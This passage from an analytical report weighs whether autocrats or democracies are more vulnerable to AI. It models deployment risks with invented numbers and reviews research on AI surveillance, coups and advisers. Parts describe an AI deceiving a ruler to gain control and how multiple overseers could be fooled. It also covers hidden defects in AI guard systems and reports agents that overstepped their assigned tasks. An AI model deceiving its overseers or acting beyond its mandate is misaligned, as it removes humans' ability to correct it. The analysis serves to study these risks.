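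The ruler still lives in the palace, and people still obey orders with his signature on them. Archigos counted Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic while another man was president, so by the same logic it would have to record that this ruler had lost power. But he has not been punished, and may not know that anything has happened. No new ruler needs him jailed to prevent his return, and his signature makes him more useful in office.

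An elected leader in a captured government would also keep her title, but only until her term ended. She would then retire like her predecessors, and the system would go on advising her successor. The autocrat loses more power because he had more of it. This loss reduces the value of his office and is separate from any risk of exile, prison or death.

Being a figurehead is not always safe, however. For decades the Merovingian kings of the Franks reigned while their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, governed. In 751 one of these officials, Pepin the Short, took the throne and sent the last Merovingian king, Childeric III, to a monastery. An AI system might have no use for a title, but the people around a captured ruler might. If the generals realised that the president was repeating what a machine told him, they could remove him to regain control, and he would then face the usual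 punishment for a ruler overthrown by officers. Capture therefore exposes an autocrat to the extra risk seen in the leader data only if somebody finds out about it.

Harari himself raises one reason to doubt that his scenario would happen. Many people expect AI to strengthen dictatorships, because the men at the centre of the Soviet Union could not process all the information that reached them, whereas an AI system gets better with more of it. He replies that such a system would still make mistakes and that a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting them. If AI does improve with more information and its mistakes do go uncorrected, the arrangement that promises a ruler the most also exposes him to capture.

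The other objection is that Harari treats software as if it had intentions. The reviewer in Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* argues that AI remains a tool that depends on goals set by humans and cannot make independent decisions without clear direction. The 2026 incidents count against part of this, because people set the goal and still did not control how the agent pursued it. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the company says its models took actions that it did not intend. But trespassing on a website to finish an assignment is very different from managing a president for years, and nothing in the incidents suggests that the agent wanted power.

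### Could one ruler switch the system off more easily?

A ruler with unchecked power can have an AI system shut down immediately, while a democracy may need a court ruling, a vote or a long dispute with the supplier. This is the best reply to the claim that dictatorships are easier to capture. Whether it holds depends on how many people can stop the system and how well the system deceives them.

Suppose a system deceives each decision-maker independently with some probability, and stays in place unless enough of them detect the deception. A ruler decides alone, while a democracy might have five decision-makers, say a cabinet, a legislature, a supreme court, an auditor and an army command. The table gives the chance that the system stays in place.

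| Who can stop the system | It deceives each one 30% of the time | It deceives each one 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 30% | 70% |
| Five bodies, any one of which can stop it | 0.2% | 17% |
| Five bodies, three of which must agree | 16% | 84% |

Harari's conclusion easily holds where any one institution can halt an AI system alone. Where a majority of five institutions must agree, they do better than a single ruler against a system that rarely fools each of them, but worse against one that usually does, because it is even more likely to fool most of them. Having five institutions also matters less if they don't judge independently. If they all read reports written by the same AI model, they will tend to be wrong together, and the democracy's chance of stopping the system will be closer to the single ruler's. Whether courts and auditors have their own sources of information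 therefore matters more for stopping such a system than how many elections a country holds.

After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services temporarily disabled part of a surveillance system that protects Vladimir Putin and his inner circle, two people told the Financial Times. Bereziuk adds in *FT*, an English account of that report, that the services turned it back on only after engineers had tested it thoroughly and tried to isolate it from the internet. Russia did not comment. If the story is accurate, it is the clearest recent example of a centralised state switching something off, and officials needed no public debate to do it.

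But they were switching off cameras, which could not influence anyone's decision to switch them off. They also knew what to look for, because another ruler had just died. They later switched the system back on, presumably because Putin is safer with it than without it. He could not do without it for long, even though it did nothing to keep itself running. A ruler who relied on an AI system for information about his own army would find it harder to do without.

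Iran's rulers had the same power to act and did not use it in time. Investor.bg reports that a member of Tehran's city council confirmed in autumn 2025 that Israel was using images from the traffic cameras. It also reports that a member of parliament's national security committee said Israel controlled all the cameras at the city's junctions. Khamenei died the following February. Centralised power makes a shutdown quick once the ruler, or someone who dares to act for him, decides on it, but does not make that decision more likely.

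A democracy can also sometimes act without its leader. The Australian agency responsible for the Medicare website confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The responsible minister's staff learned of it two days later, and the prime minister's office two days after that. The agency had taken five days to confirm the weakness, because nobody looked at OpenAI's email for a day and a half and staff began to validate its claim only after the weekend. The website was of modest importance, and ministers would certainly have wanted a say in shutting down something that the police or the army relied on. Even so, it is useful to have mid-level officials who may act on their own authority and expect no punishment for a false alarm, and an autocrat who fears his subordinates has reason to deny them that freedom.

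Centralised power is most useful against AI failures that everyone can see. If drones attack a crowd, a dictator can ground them without consulting anybody, provided they still respond to commands. Centralised power is nearly useless against an AI that gradually gains control by deceiving the ruler, because nobody else can give the order to stop it.

### Universal catastrophe

In September 2026 two researchers warned that AI could wipe out all humans within a decade, and CNA mentions their warning among the reasons for growing public alarm. That danger is the same for every kind of leader.

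One might even infer from the leader data that a catastrophe that kills everyone would take less from an autocrat than from an elected leader. Suppose both are 60 and could expect to live to 85. The elected leader has two years left in office and expects 23 years of retirement. The autocrat expects to hold power for ten more years and then be executed. If everyone died tonight, the elected leader would lose 25 years of life and the autocrat would lose ten, which is another case of truncated punishment.

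Few rulers are that sure of their fate, and even among ousted nondemocratic leaders, only 7% lost their lives within the period that Archigos covers. An autocrat may also value a year in power more than an elected leader values several in retirement, and a monarch may care about a dynasty he expects to last for centuries. Either motive could make a ruler more careful than an elected leader about a catastrophe that affects everyone, but neither depends on what happens to deposed rulers.

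## When would personal danger weigh against deploying unreliable AI?

A ruler considering an AI system for his own protection must weigh the rivals it might stop against the ways it might fail. The calculation in the opening section included only failures that would remove him from office. The model below adds failures that would be catastrophic for everyone. It was made for this report with invented numbers, to illustrate which quantities matter.

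### The ruler's choice in symbols

Take a fixed period, say two years. By the end of it the ruler has kept his office, lost it and suffered punishment, or died along with everyone else. A safe retirement counts as 0, and the symbols mean the following:

- V is the value of still holding office.
- −L is the value of ouster followed by punishment. (L takes the place of the earlier P.)
- −D is the value of a universal catastrophe.
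- h is the chance of punished ouster without the system.
- r is the share of h that the system removes. (Earlier, r was a number of percentage points.)
- q is the chance of punished ouster that the system adds through a regime-ending failure.
- k is the chance that the system brings universal catastrophe.
- b is any other benefit to the ruler, such as money saved.

Without the system, the ruler keeps office with probability 1 − h and meets punishment with probability h. The period is worth

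(1 − h)V − hL = V − h(V + L).

With the system, and as long as no catastrophe happens, his chance of punished ouster is

h′ = h(1 − r) + q.

Catastrophe has probability k, which leaves 1 − k for the ordinary outcomes. The period is now worth

(1 − k)[V − h′(V + L)] − kD + b.

The gain from deploying is the difference between the two values. Leaving aside the terms that contain k, it is

(h − h′)(V + L) + b = (hr − q)(V + L) + b,

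because h − h′ = h − h(1 − r) − q = hr − q. The terms with k add up to −k[D + V − h′(V + L)], which is the catastrophe itself plus the loss of whatever the ruler would otherwise have had. Writing that out in full, the gain from deploying is

(hr − q)(V + L) − k[D + (1 − h′)V − h′L] + b.

### What a harsher penalty changes

The system takes away danger hr and adds danger q, so hr − q is its net effect on the ruler's safety. If L rises by one unit, the gain from deploying changes by

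hr + kh′ − q.

A harsher penalty therefore favours deployment when hr + kh′ is greater than q, and caution when hr + kh′ is less than q. As in the simpler calculation, greater personal danger magnifies the system's effect on the ruler's safety but does not determine whether that effect is good or bad.

The term kh′ accounts for the fact that a catastrophe would also spare the ruler any punishment. It is normally tiny, for example 0.0002 if k is 0.5% and h′ is 4%. It would matter only to a ruler who was nearly certain of a terrible end and was using a system with a serious chance of killing everyone.

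In the table, V is 1, D is 5, k is 0.005 and b is 0. When L is 0, the ousted ruler retires safely, and when L is 3, his punishment is three times as bad as holding office is good.

| Ruler and system | Gain if L = 0 | Gain if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly secure ruler, no protection (h = 0.05, r = 0, q = 0.01) | −0.0397 | −0.0688 |
| Fairly secure ruler, some protection (h = 0.05, r = 0.4, q = 0.01) | −0.0198 | +0.0108 |
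| Ruler near ouster, some protection (h = 0.5, r = 0.4, q = 0.1) | +0.072 | +0.378 |

For example, the fairly secure ruler with some protection and a harsh penalty has h′ = 0.04, so his gain is

(0.02 − 0.01) × 4 − 0.005 × (5 + 0.96 − 0.12) = 0.04 − 0.0292 = 0.0108.

The argument that autocrats will be cautious is right when the system doesn't protect them, such as software that runs the tax office. Both rulers turn it down, and the one who fears punishment has more reason to. When the system removes 40% of the danger from rivals, fear of punishment turns deployment from a small loss into a small gain. As in gambling for resurrection, the ruler near ouster accepts a system with a one in ten chance of bringing him down, because his total risk still falls from 50% to 40%.

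With these numbers, the fairly secure ruler with a safe retirement would deploy the system only if it removed about 80% of his existing risk, while the ruler who faced punishment would need it to remove only about 35%. The catastrophe is the main reason the ruler with a safe retirement holds back, since it accounts for 0.0297 of his 0.0397 loss when the system gives no protection. A larger k or D would make both rulers more cautious.

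### What a frightened ruler would pay for

The argument's conclusion concerns controllability, which is a slightly different matter from the wish to deploy. Set k to 0 for simplicity. The ruler then deploys as long as

q < hr + b ÷ (V + L).

If the system has no side benefits, the frightened ruler and the comfortable one tolerate the same failure risk, hr, whatever the value of L, although the frightened one has more at stake in getting the decision right. If there are side benefits, the frightened ruler tolerates less risk. Suppose b is 0.05 and the system gives no protection from rivals. The ruler with a safe retirement would accept up to a 5% chance of a regime-ending failure, and the ruler with L at 3 would accept up to 1.25%. With 40% protection and h at 0.05, the limits rise to 7% and 3.25%.

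Exposure also makes a ruler willing to give up more for a safer system. Cutting q by half a percentage point is worth 0.005 to the comfortable ruler and 0.02 to the exposed one. If hiring outside engineers to do it meant giving up 0.01, only the exposed ruler would hire them.

He would still refuse some safeguards. Suppose a human crew stationed beside the palace drones with an off switch would also cut q by half a point, but the crew could join a plot, which would lower r from 40% to 20%. If h is 0.05, he loses one point of protection to gain half a point of reliability, and he refuses however harsh the penalty is. A ruler whose h was only 0.01 would lose 0.2 points and accept. So a ruler who fears punishment should be willing to spend money on testing, but if he also fears his own men, he is reluctant to let anyone else stop the system.

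The penalty also gives him no reason to spend more on preventing universal catastrophe. A one-point cut in k is worth about 0.06 to the secure rulers in the table, and very slightly less to those with more to fear from ouster. Some tests, such as a search for hidden goals, might reduce both q and k, in which case his concern for himself would make other people somewhat safer too.

### Does AI prevent revolts?

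All this depends on r, which researchers have measured only indirectly. The most careful evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. About 28,000 of the contracts came from police and other security bodies.

Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of this software would not show its effect, because police buy it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread between observations, its police bought about a fifth of a standard deviation more AI in the following quarter. The model predicts roughly this, since protection is worth more where the danger is higher, but the buyers were local police departments whose chiefs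 were in no danger of exile.

To estimate whether police AI reduces unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather on a particular day but is not affected by police software. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in places with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of weather that favours unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone did not reduce it.

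AI contracts signed by bodies outside the security services, such as banks, hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that well-run local governments both buy AI and have fewer protests. The estimate for AI without cameras is fairly fragile because it is only borderline statistically significant in two of the four versions. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

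Estimating r takes some guesswork. Protesters and rebels together carried out about 17% of the forced removals that Goemans and colleagues could describe. If AI cut the danger from both by a quarter and left the danger from soldiers unchanged, r would be about 4%. For the average autocrat who came to power by the rules, whose chance of punishment through forced removal was about 11% over five years, that would lower the risk by less than half a percentage point. A system with more than about a one in 200 chance of bringing him down would leave him worse off, and he should be more cautious if the penalty is harsher.

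That calculation may understate r, because protest seems to have become more dangerous to rulers. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright, in work summarised by Democracy Digest, consider mass protest the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime today. If revolts made up half of a ruler's danger, cutting them by a quarter or a half would put r between 12% and 25%, and the average autocrat could then accept a failure risk of 1.4% to 2.8%. But a smaller response to the weather among thousands of local incidents does not establish that revolution is less likely, since a technology might stop most pension protests and still fail to stop an uprising that brings down the government.

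Other evidence is weaker. Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors report that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 since. They connect this with digital tools, partly because, as the think tank CNAS (2020) summarised, software can watch far more people than informers could, at much less cost. But the increase dates from 2000, well before police forces bought modern facial recognition, so AI can explain at most the later part of it. These figures also describe regimes, which can outlive several rulers. In *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, Félix, Duarte and colleagues mention a documented correlation between AI deployment and less unrest, but their paper develops a theory of how AI might hinder the overthrow of a ruler and gives no new estimate.

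Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising while surveillance has deepened. They accept that unrest could have risen further without the cameras, so this does not contradict the weather study. They suspect that AI helps governments that are becoming autocratic, which can now buy systems they could never have built, more than it helps established autocracies, which already had informers in every neighbourhood. If so, r may be lowest in the states closest to the frontier of AI.

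### Why protection may fail in a crisis

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better software will not remove the main obstacle to finding dangerous people with AI. Officials have to set a threshold for flagging people, and lowering it to miss fewer real opponents means arresting more harmless people. Because real opponents are rare, false alarms far outnumber them. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 others, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

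They accept that AI is good at confirming who somebody is once the state already has a suspect or a recording. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes two such cases in Russia. A 15-year-old girl wrote Alexei Navalny's surname on a bus stop in a district that officers were monitoring, and surveillance footage led to a pensioner who had written an anti-war slogan on buildings. Cases like these may well frighten other people into silence, but we can learn little from them about whether the state could have found a conspiracy before the conspirators acted.

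In the autumn of 2022, protests against China's pandemic controls spread across several cities despite years of investment in surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian trace part of the anger to the automated system that assigned people a colour, which determined whether they could travel. That summer, officials in Henan province had reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. In the model, resentment at such misuse counts as part of q or as a reduction in r. A ruler who heard only about arrests would overlook it.

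Iran had AI-assisted street cameras to enforce its dress code, but they did not stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed 30,000. Even with AI surveillance, the government still depended on armed men being willing to fire.

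The software may also become less reliable just when a ruler needs it. A paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023) used an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship to show that people who fear punishment leave less useful information for AI to learn from. Automated censorship became less accurate as earlier repression rose, and its accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to say what they really thought. More data did not easily solve the problem.

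This matters for the ruler near ouster, whose calculated gain was the largest but depended on the system removing 40% of a 50% risk under conditions it has never operated in. If the system removed only 10% of that risk during a crisis and q stayed at 0.1, his risk would rise from 50% to 55%, and with L at 3 his gain of 0.378 would become a loss of 0.219.

### Does AI protect a ruler from his own officers?

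Soldiers have removed more rulers than protesters have, so a large r would have to come mainly from preventing coups. There seems to be no published estimate of whether AI prevents coups. Such an estimate would be hard to make because coups are rare, plotters hide, and a government that stopped a coup with AI would have little reason to explain how.

False alarms are less of a problem for the ruler here. Suppose there are 2,000 officers with troops or keys, and 20 of them are plotting. A 99% accurate system would flag about 20 plotters and 20 loyal officers, so half of its alarms would be right. A 90% accurate system would flag 18 plotters and 198 loyal officers, so one in twelve alarms would be right. A ruler can have 216 men watched more closely. If he arrests them all, he may provoke the coup he was trying to prevent, as Idi Amin's purge did.

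But even 90% is optimistic. A country may have had only three coups in fifty years, which is very little data to train a system on. Officers who know that software monitors their messages will talk in person instead, and those conversations leave no record, unlike embezzlement, which usually leaves a trail of payments.

China has tried the easier task of using software to monitor officials. According to the essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Software can therefore uncover information about a ruler's subordinates, but they may have enough influence to get rid of it. Military officers would have more influence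 than civilian bureaucrats because they control weapons.

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a ruler can use surveillance to identify his opponents but still needs people to arrest them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI and gave a larger share of the new jobs to desk staff. The state then relies on fewer patrolmen and depends more on the people who interpret the software's output.

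A ruler could escape the last-mile problem by replacing the enforcers as well, which worries Davidson and colleagues. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups, and officials have resigned rather than carry out orders they thought illegal. Machines that fully replaced them and obeyed one person would remove that check. They would also leave a plotting general with no troops to lead, so r could be very high. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses human experts and robots that can do soldiers' physical work, which they said in 2025 was far beyond existing technology. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no ruler is known to have replaced his guards with machines.

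Replacing human guards with AI would also concentrate the ruler's risk. Human guards have different friends, grudges and prices, so a plotter must win them over a few at a time, and one of them may reveal the plot. Davidson and colleagues note that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. A hidden loyalty or shared defect would then affect every drone at once. The ruler's ordinary risk might fall to almost nothing, while all of q came from a single event that left nobody to defend him. He would also find q hard to estimate, because the drones could serve perfectly for years with or without the defect.

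The essay on automated henchmen raises a more ordinary problem. Somebody has to build, repair and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge the work. The essay calls these engineers digital praetorians, after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes killed them. If the engineers made a deal with a challenger, they would not need to attack the ruler. They could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail at a crucial moment. The ruler now depends on perhaps a few dozen specialists instead of thousands of soldiers. That might be better for him, since he can watch a few dozen people closely and pay them very well, but they are also much harder to replace.

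Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI systems and would have to rent them. OpenAI and Oracle, for instance, will run the large data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi. The essay compares renting with the old practice of hiring foreign guards, who have no local following and no relatives in rival factions. Renting lowers the risk of a palace coup but lets a foreign government cut the ruler off. In June 2026, an American export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company turned them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. If a ruler's palace drones had depended on those models, the shutdown would have lasted long enough for a coup.

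AI could still be useful to a ruler even if it never stopped a plot. Autocrats often prefer mediocre commanders because capable ones make dangerous rivals. If AI monitoring made a ruler confident enough to appoint capable generals, his army would improve, which counts toward b. But his generals would also be more dangerous, and his safety would depend on the monitoring.

### Trials, partial use and rivals who react

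The model treats deployment as a single decision on known odds and assumes that rulers judge q correctly. It leaves out retirement under established rules, so it fits a personalist ruler better than a party chief who can retire with a pension. It also leaves out gradual capture, which would reduce V without an ouster.

A ruler who can test a system first may reasonably wait. Suppose he thinks there is a three in four chance that q is zero and a one in four chance that it is 4%. The average is 1%, so with hr at 2 points he gains 1 point of safety by deploying at once. If a trial could reveal q, he would deploy only if it were zero and gain 1.5 points on average. He goes without protection during the trial, so it is worth running only if it takes less than a third of the period. The extra half point counts for four times as much when L is 3 as when L is 0. Fear of punishment can therefore make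 a ruler test more carefully even when it also makes him more eager to have the system. A trial does not help if the dangerous behavior would appear only outside it.

A ruler can also deploy only part of a system. Suppose software for ranking officers has an r of 15% and a q of 0.2%, and adding armed drones raises these to 40% and 2%. When h is 5%, the software alone lowers his risk by 0.55 points, and the full package does not lower it. He would therefore stop at the software. When h is 50%, the software alone lowers his risk by 7.3 points and the full package by 18, so he would add the drones. His choice depends mostly on how likely he thinks he is to fall, and changing L does not affect it as long as side benefits and catastrophe are small.

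Installing the system could itself provoke a coup. If the officers learn that the drones arrive in spring, those who were only half inclined to move against the ruler have a reason to act before then. In the example with h at 0.05, r at 0.4 and q at 0.01, the system makes him one percentage point safer, so an extra one-point risk of a coup during installation would cancel the benefit. He could install it in secret, but then fewer engineers could examine it.

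Foreign competition, by contrast, favors deployment. Suppose that refusing a system would add s to the ruler's chance of ouster, because his generals would blame him for falling behind a neighbor. The net effect of deploying on his safety becomes hr + s − q. Even a system with no protective value is then worth having if s exceeds q, and a harsher penalty for losing office strengthens the case for it. Competition also weakens the one restraint that doesn't depend on his personal exposure, the risk of universal catastrophe. If the neighbor's systems could cause such a catastrophe by themselves, refusing his own would spare the ruler only the part of the risk that his own systems would add.

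## Would a ruler recognise the danger in time?

The calculations about deploying AI assumed that a ruler can judge q, the chance that a system's failure brings him down, and k, the chance that it causes a universal catastrophe. In practice he would learn about both from officials, suppliers and his own software. If their reports convince him that a system is safe, fear of exile or execution won't make him careful with it.

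### Why bad news reaches an autocrat late

During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported grain harvests far larger than the real ones, partly because the party had punished people who reported less. The state based its share of the grain on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. A subordinate who can lose his career or his freedom for reporting bad news has reason to make the news sound better, and officials at each level above him can exaggerate it further.

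Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the same of reports about AI. Local officials may suppress a surveillance system's alerts when leaders demand stability, and inflate the number of threats when leaders demand vigilance. Software vendors may overstate the system's reliability. Because the results look like hard data, leaders are tempted to "mistake measurement for knowledge".

Errors may also last longer in an autocracy, which Harari argues has no mechanism for correcting them. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that software trained on biased data can reinforce the bias, and he expects this to be worse under authoritarian governments. He and two colleagues had made this case in the essay *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), whose claims he describes as plausible but not proven.

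Rulers know that their subordinates flatter them, and some work around it. Farrell mentions opinion polls that only officials may read and systems for collecting petitions. These can reveal anger about wages or corruption, but if only a dozen engineers knew about a fault in the palace drones, polls and petitions would not reveal it. Those engineers work for the interior minister, who persuaded the president to buy the drones.

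### Loyal advisers or competent ones

Even an honest official can report only the dangers he understands. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) suggest why a rational ruler might choose advisers who understand less. They try to explain why Vladimir Putin invaded in early 2022, when most analysts expected him to bluff because an invasion would harm Russia so much. They cite accounts that he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not support the war. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* describes the decision as falling to "just a few people close to Putin who acted like yes-men".

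In the model, a ruler does not know whether he is vulnerable to a challenger or safe. He can take a precaution that lowers his payoff but always keeps him in office. Without it, he loses office if he is vulnerable. He appoints an adviser to find out whether he is vulnerable, and chooses how competent the adviser is. Let t be the probability that the adviser's finding is correct, from one half (a guess) to 1 (certainty).

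An adviser who discovers that the ruler is vulnerable can say that all is well and collect a reward, R, when the challenger wins. But if the finding was mistaken, the ruler survives and punishes the lie. Let g be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, w the wage of an honest adviser and z the punishment. The adviser lies if

R > w + (w + z) × (1 − g)(1 − t) ÷ (g × t).

The right-hand side shrinks as t rises, so a smaller reward is enough to win over a competent adviser. Someone who is sure that the ruler will fall has little punishment to fear, whereas a mediocre adviser may have misread the situation and could be punished if the ruler survives.

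The ruler knows only how such rewards are distributed. If u is the chance that the adviser lies after discovering a danger, the ruler's chance of falling is

g × t × u + g × (1 − t).

The first term covers betrayal and the second covers honest mistakes. The table uses invented numbers. The ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, the punishment is three times the wage, and rewards average three times the wage and follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are more common than large ones.

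| Adviser's findings are correct | Reward needed to buy a lie | Ruler falls | Ruler takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 wage | 14.3% | 5.7% |
| 85% of the time | 3.8 wages | 7.8% | 20.9% |
| 80% of the time | 5.0 wages | 7.0% | 26.0% |

A more competent adviser spares the ruler needless precautions but is more likely to betray him. With these numbers, the ruler prefers the 80% adviser to the 85% one once losing power would be more than about seven times as bad for him as taking the precaution. A ruler who expects to be executed after his ouster is more likely to be past that point than one who expects a pension. So the personal danger that is supposed to make him careful about AI also leads him to choose worse advisers.

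Over time, repression leaves a ruler with less competent advisers. As in *The Killing Game*, a ruler who kills his rival gains some quiet but is more likely to be killed himself if he falls. Because losing power is now more dangerous for him, he chooses still less competent people. Egorov and Sonin call the result a degenerate autocracy. Rulers who spare their rivals can risk having better advisers, but the model always has an equilibrium in which every winner kills his rival.

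Egorov and Sonin say that repression ultimately makes a fatal mistake more likely, but in their equations for a single power struggle, the ruler accepts a worse adviser because he is overthrown less often with one, as the last two rows of the table show. He does so even though this leads him to take needless precautions. They explain disasters such as the 2022 invasion separately, by arguing that weak advisers also give bad advice where betrayal is not an issue.

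Many AI failures would be of that kind. If the drones have a hidden defect that nobody intended, no challenger is paying the adviser to conceal it, and the ruler would want the most competent person he could find. But he chose his advisers to guard against coups, and the 80% adviser misses one danger in five.

The paper presents a theory and illustrates it with cases chosen because they ended badly. It cites other studies that confirm the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but also notes that Francisco Franco brought capable economic reformers into Spain's government in the late 1950s, after a sharp fall in repression. A ruler who appoints two advisers can choose more competent people, because each adviser fears that the other will tell the truth. But he still chooses less competent ones as the stakes rise.

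An AI adviser might seem to remove the trade-off, since a challenger cannot win it over by offering it a ministry, but a ruler would find its loyalty harder to judge than a human adviser's. In the example, an adviser who was right 85% of the time and never lied would cut the ruler's chance of falling from 7.8% to 3%, and the ruler with most to fear from his own officials would gain most. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that a politician can evaluate a human adviser's record, affiliations and commitments but cannot inspect the training that shapes a language model's answers, and that a model's biases can change between versions. A ruler who consulted only the software would also be the one person whom, in Harari's argument, an AI system needs to deceive.

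### What citizens hide from the regime's software

A paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" by the political scientist Eddie Yang found that repression leaves automated censorship with poor data to learn from, especially for a crisis. According to Farrell, Yang used a Chinese social media company's model for detecting politically sensitive content to score 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter.

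Yang then tried to improve the software. Adding more posts from the censored platform made almost no difference, while adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved its accuracy significantly. A later version of the paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports the same pattern and renames it the "authoritarian data problem". The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law says in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that the coded language Chinese users invent often looks nothing like what people write on Western platforms, and that the imported data does not make up for what censorship removes. Yang and Law can both be right if foreign posts improve the software but only partly replace the censored ones.

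The experiment measured how well software identifies sensitive posts, which is narrower than how well a ruler understands his country. But it shows how a failure can stay hidden until a crisis. A ruler who tested such a system in a quiet year would be satisfied with it and would underestimate q.

Later work suggests that the problem limits censorship software but doesn't make it useless. *How Automated Censorship Works in China* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) examines a commercial system from a leading Chinese internet company. The system's decisions differed notably from those of human censors, but it was good at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Human reviewers also make up for some of the software's weaknesses, and Law says they still make the final judgement in ambiguous cases. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Putin talking about organ transplants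 and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat then found that his joke about immortality had vanished from his phone and had never reached his colleague. The censors could react quickly because they knew which topic to block.

A ruler who consults a language model trained on texts his censors approved may also get his own propaganda back and mistake it for an independent opinion. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared software trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with software trained on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia, and found that the two associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and events in Chinese history. A later study by Yang, Roberts and others, described in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, found that small changes to the training data systematically changed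 a model's answers to political questions.

Some autocrats may be well informed. The economist David Yang (2024) argues in *China: Autocracy 2.0* that China has used economic incentives, an advanced bureaucracy and technology to learn a great deal about its society, though it may return to cruder control as growth slows. The political scientist Jennifer Pan says in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that nobody knows whether language models will help regimes handle information more efficiently, because the models also produce so much more text to sort through.

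### What elected leaders hear

An elected leader has critics who gain from exposing her mistakes. An engineer who finds a fault can take it to a newspaper, and an opposition politician can ask about it in parliament. The messages about the Medicare breach, for instance, became public because an Australian senator requested them. But such scrutiny often comes after the damage, and it doesn't prevent large misjudgements. Egorov and Sonin mention the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the government greatly underestimated the cost of the civil war and of reconstruction. They add that the war did not threaten stability in the United States as Putin's war has threatened it in Russia.

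Elections also make leaders focus on the short term. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. A prime minister who delays an AI system to have it tested would be in the same position as one who builds flood defences, because nobody would see the disaster she prevented.

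Companies that lobby elected governments can also distort what leaders hear. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second crash of that model in five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The United States waited until 13 March, after Boeing's chief executive had called President Trump to assure him it was safe. China's speed is weak evidence that autocrats are more alert to technical danger, since the manufacturer was foreign and the two countries were in a trade dispute. An autocrat would probably hear similar reassurance if his nephew owned the company that supplied the palace drones, and newspapers would not report it.

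### Estimating a failure that has never happened

Rulers know what coups look like. A ruler whose country has had three in fifty years can estimate the risk at about 6% a year. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%, but he can also look at neighbouring countries and watch for signs such as unexplained troop movements. No one has a record to consult for AI failures that bring down governments.

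A ruler may read too much into a period without trouble. To be 95% sure, from experience alone, that the chance of a regime-ending failure in two years is below 1%, he would need about 300 trouble-free runs of two years each. Running 300 copies of the system at once would not be a substitute, because they could share a defect that appears only during a mutiny. Experience is even less informative about k, because a universal catastrophe would leave no ruler to look back on it. Engineers can examine the system and try to provoke failures, but the ruler still has to trust someone to interpret the results.

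Errors in estimating q matter most when the system does protect the ruler from ouster. In the model, the system would cut a fairly secure ruler's risk of punished ouster by 40%, from 5% to 3%. If q is really 3%, the system makes him 1 percentage point less safe overall, but he will think it makes him 2 points safer if he treats the absence of past failures as proof that q is zero.

Psychological research suggests that a ruler could be either too trusting of AI or too cautious about it. People tend to overrate dangers that come easily to mind, which for a president in a coup-prone country would mean his officers. They also tend to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, which would make him wary of a new AI system. There seems to be no evidence on which tendency is stronger in rulers who are considering AI.

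### Does suspicion protect a ruler?

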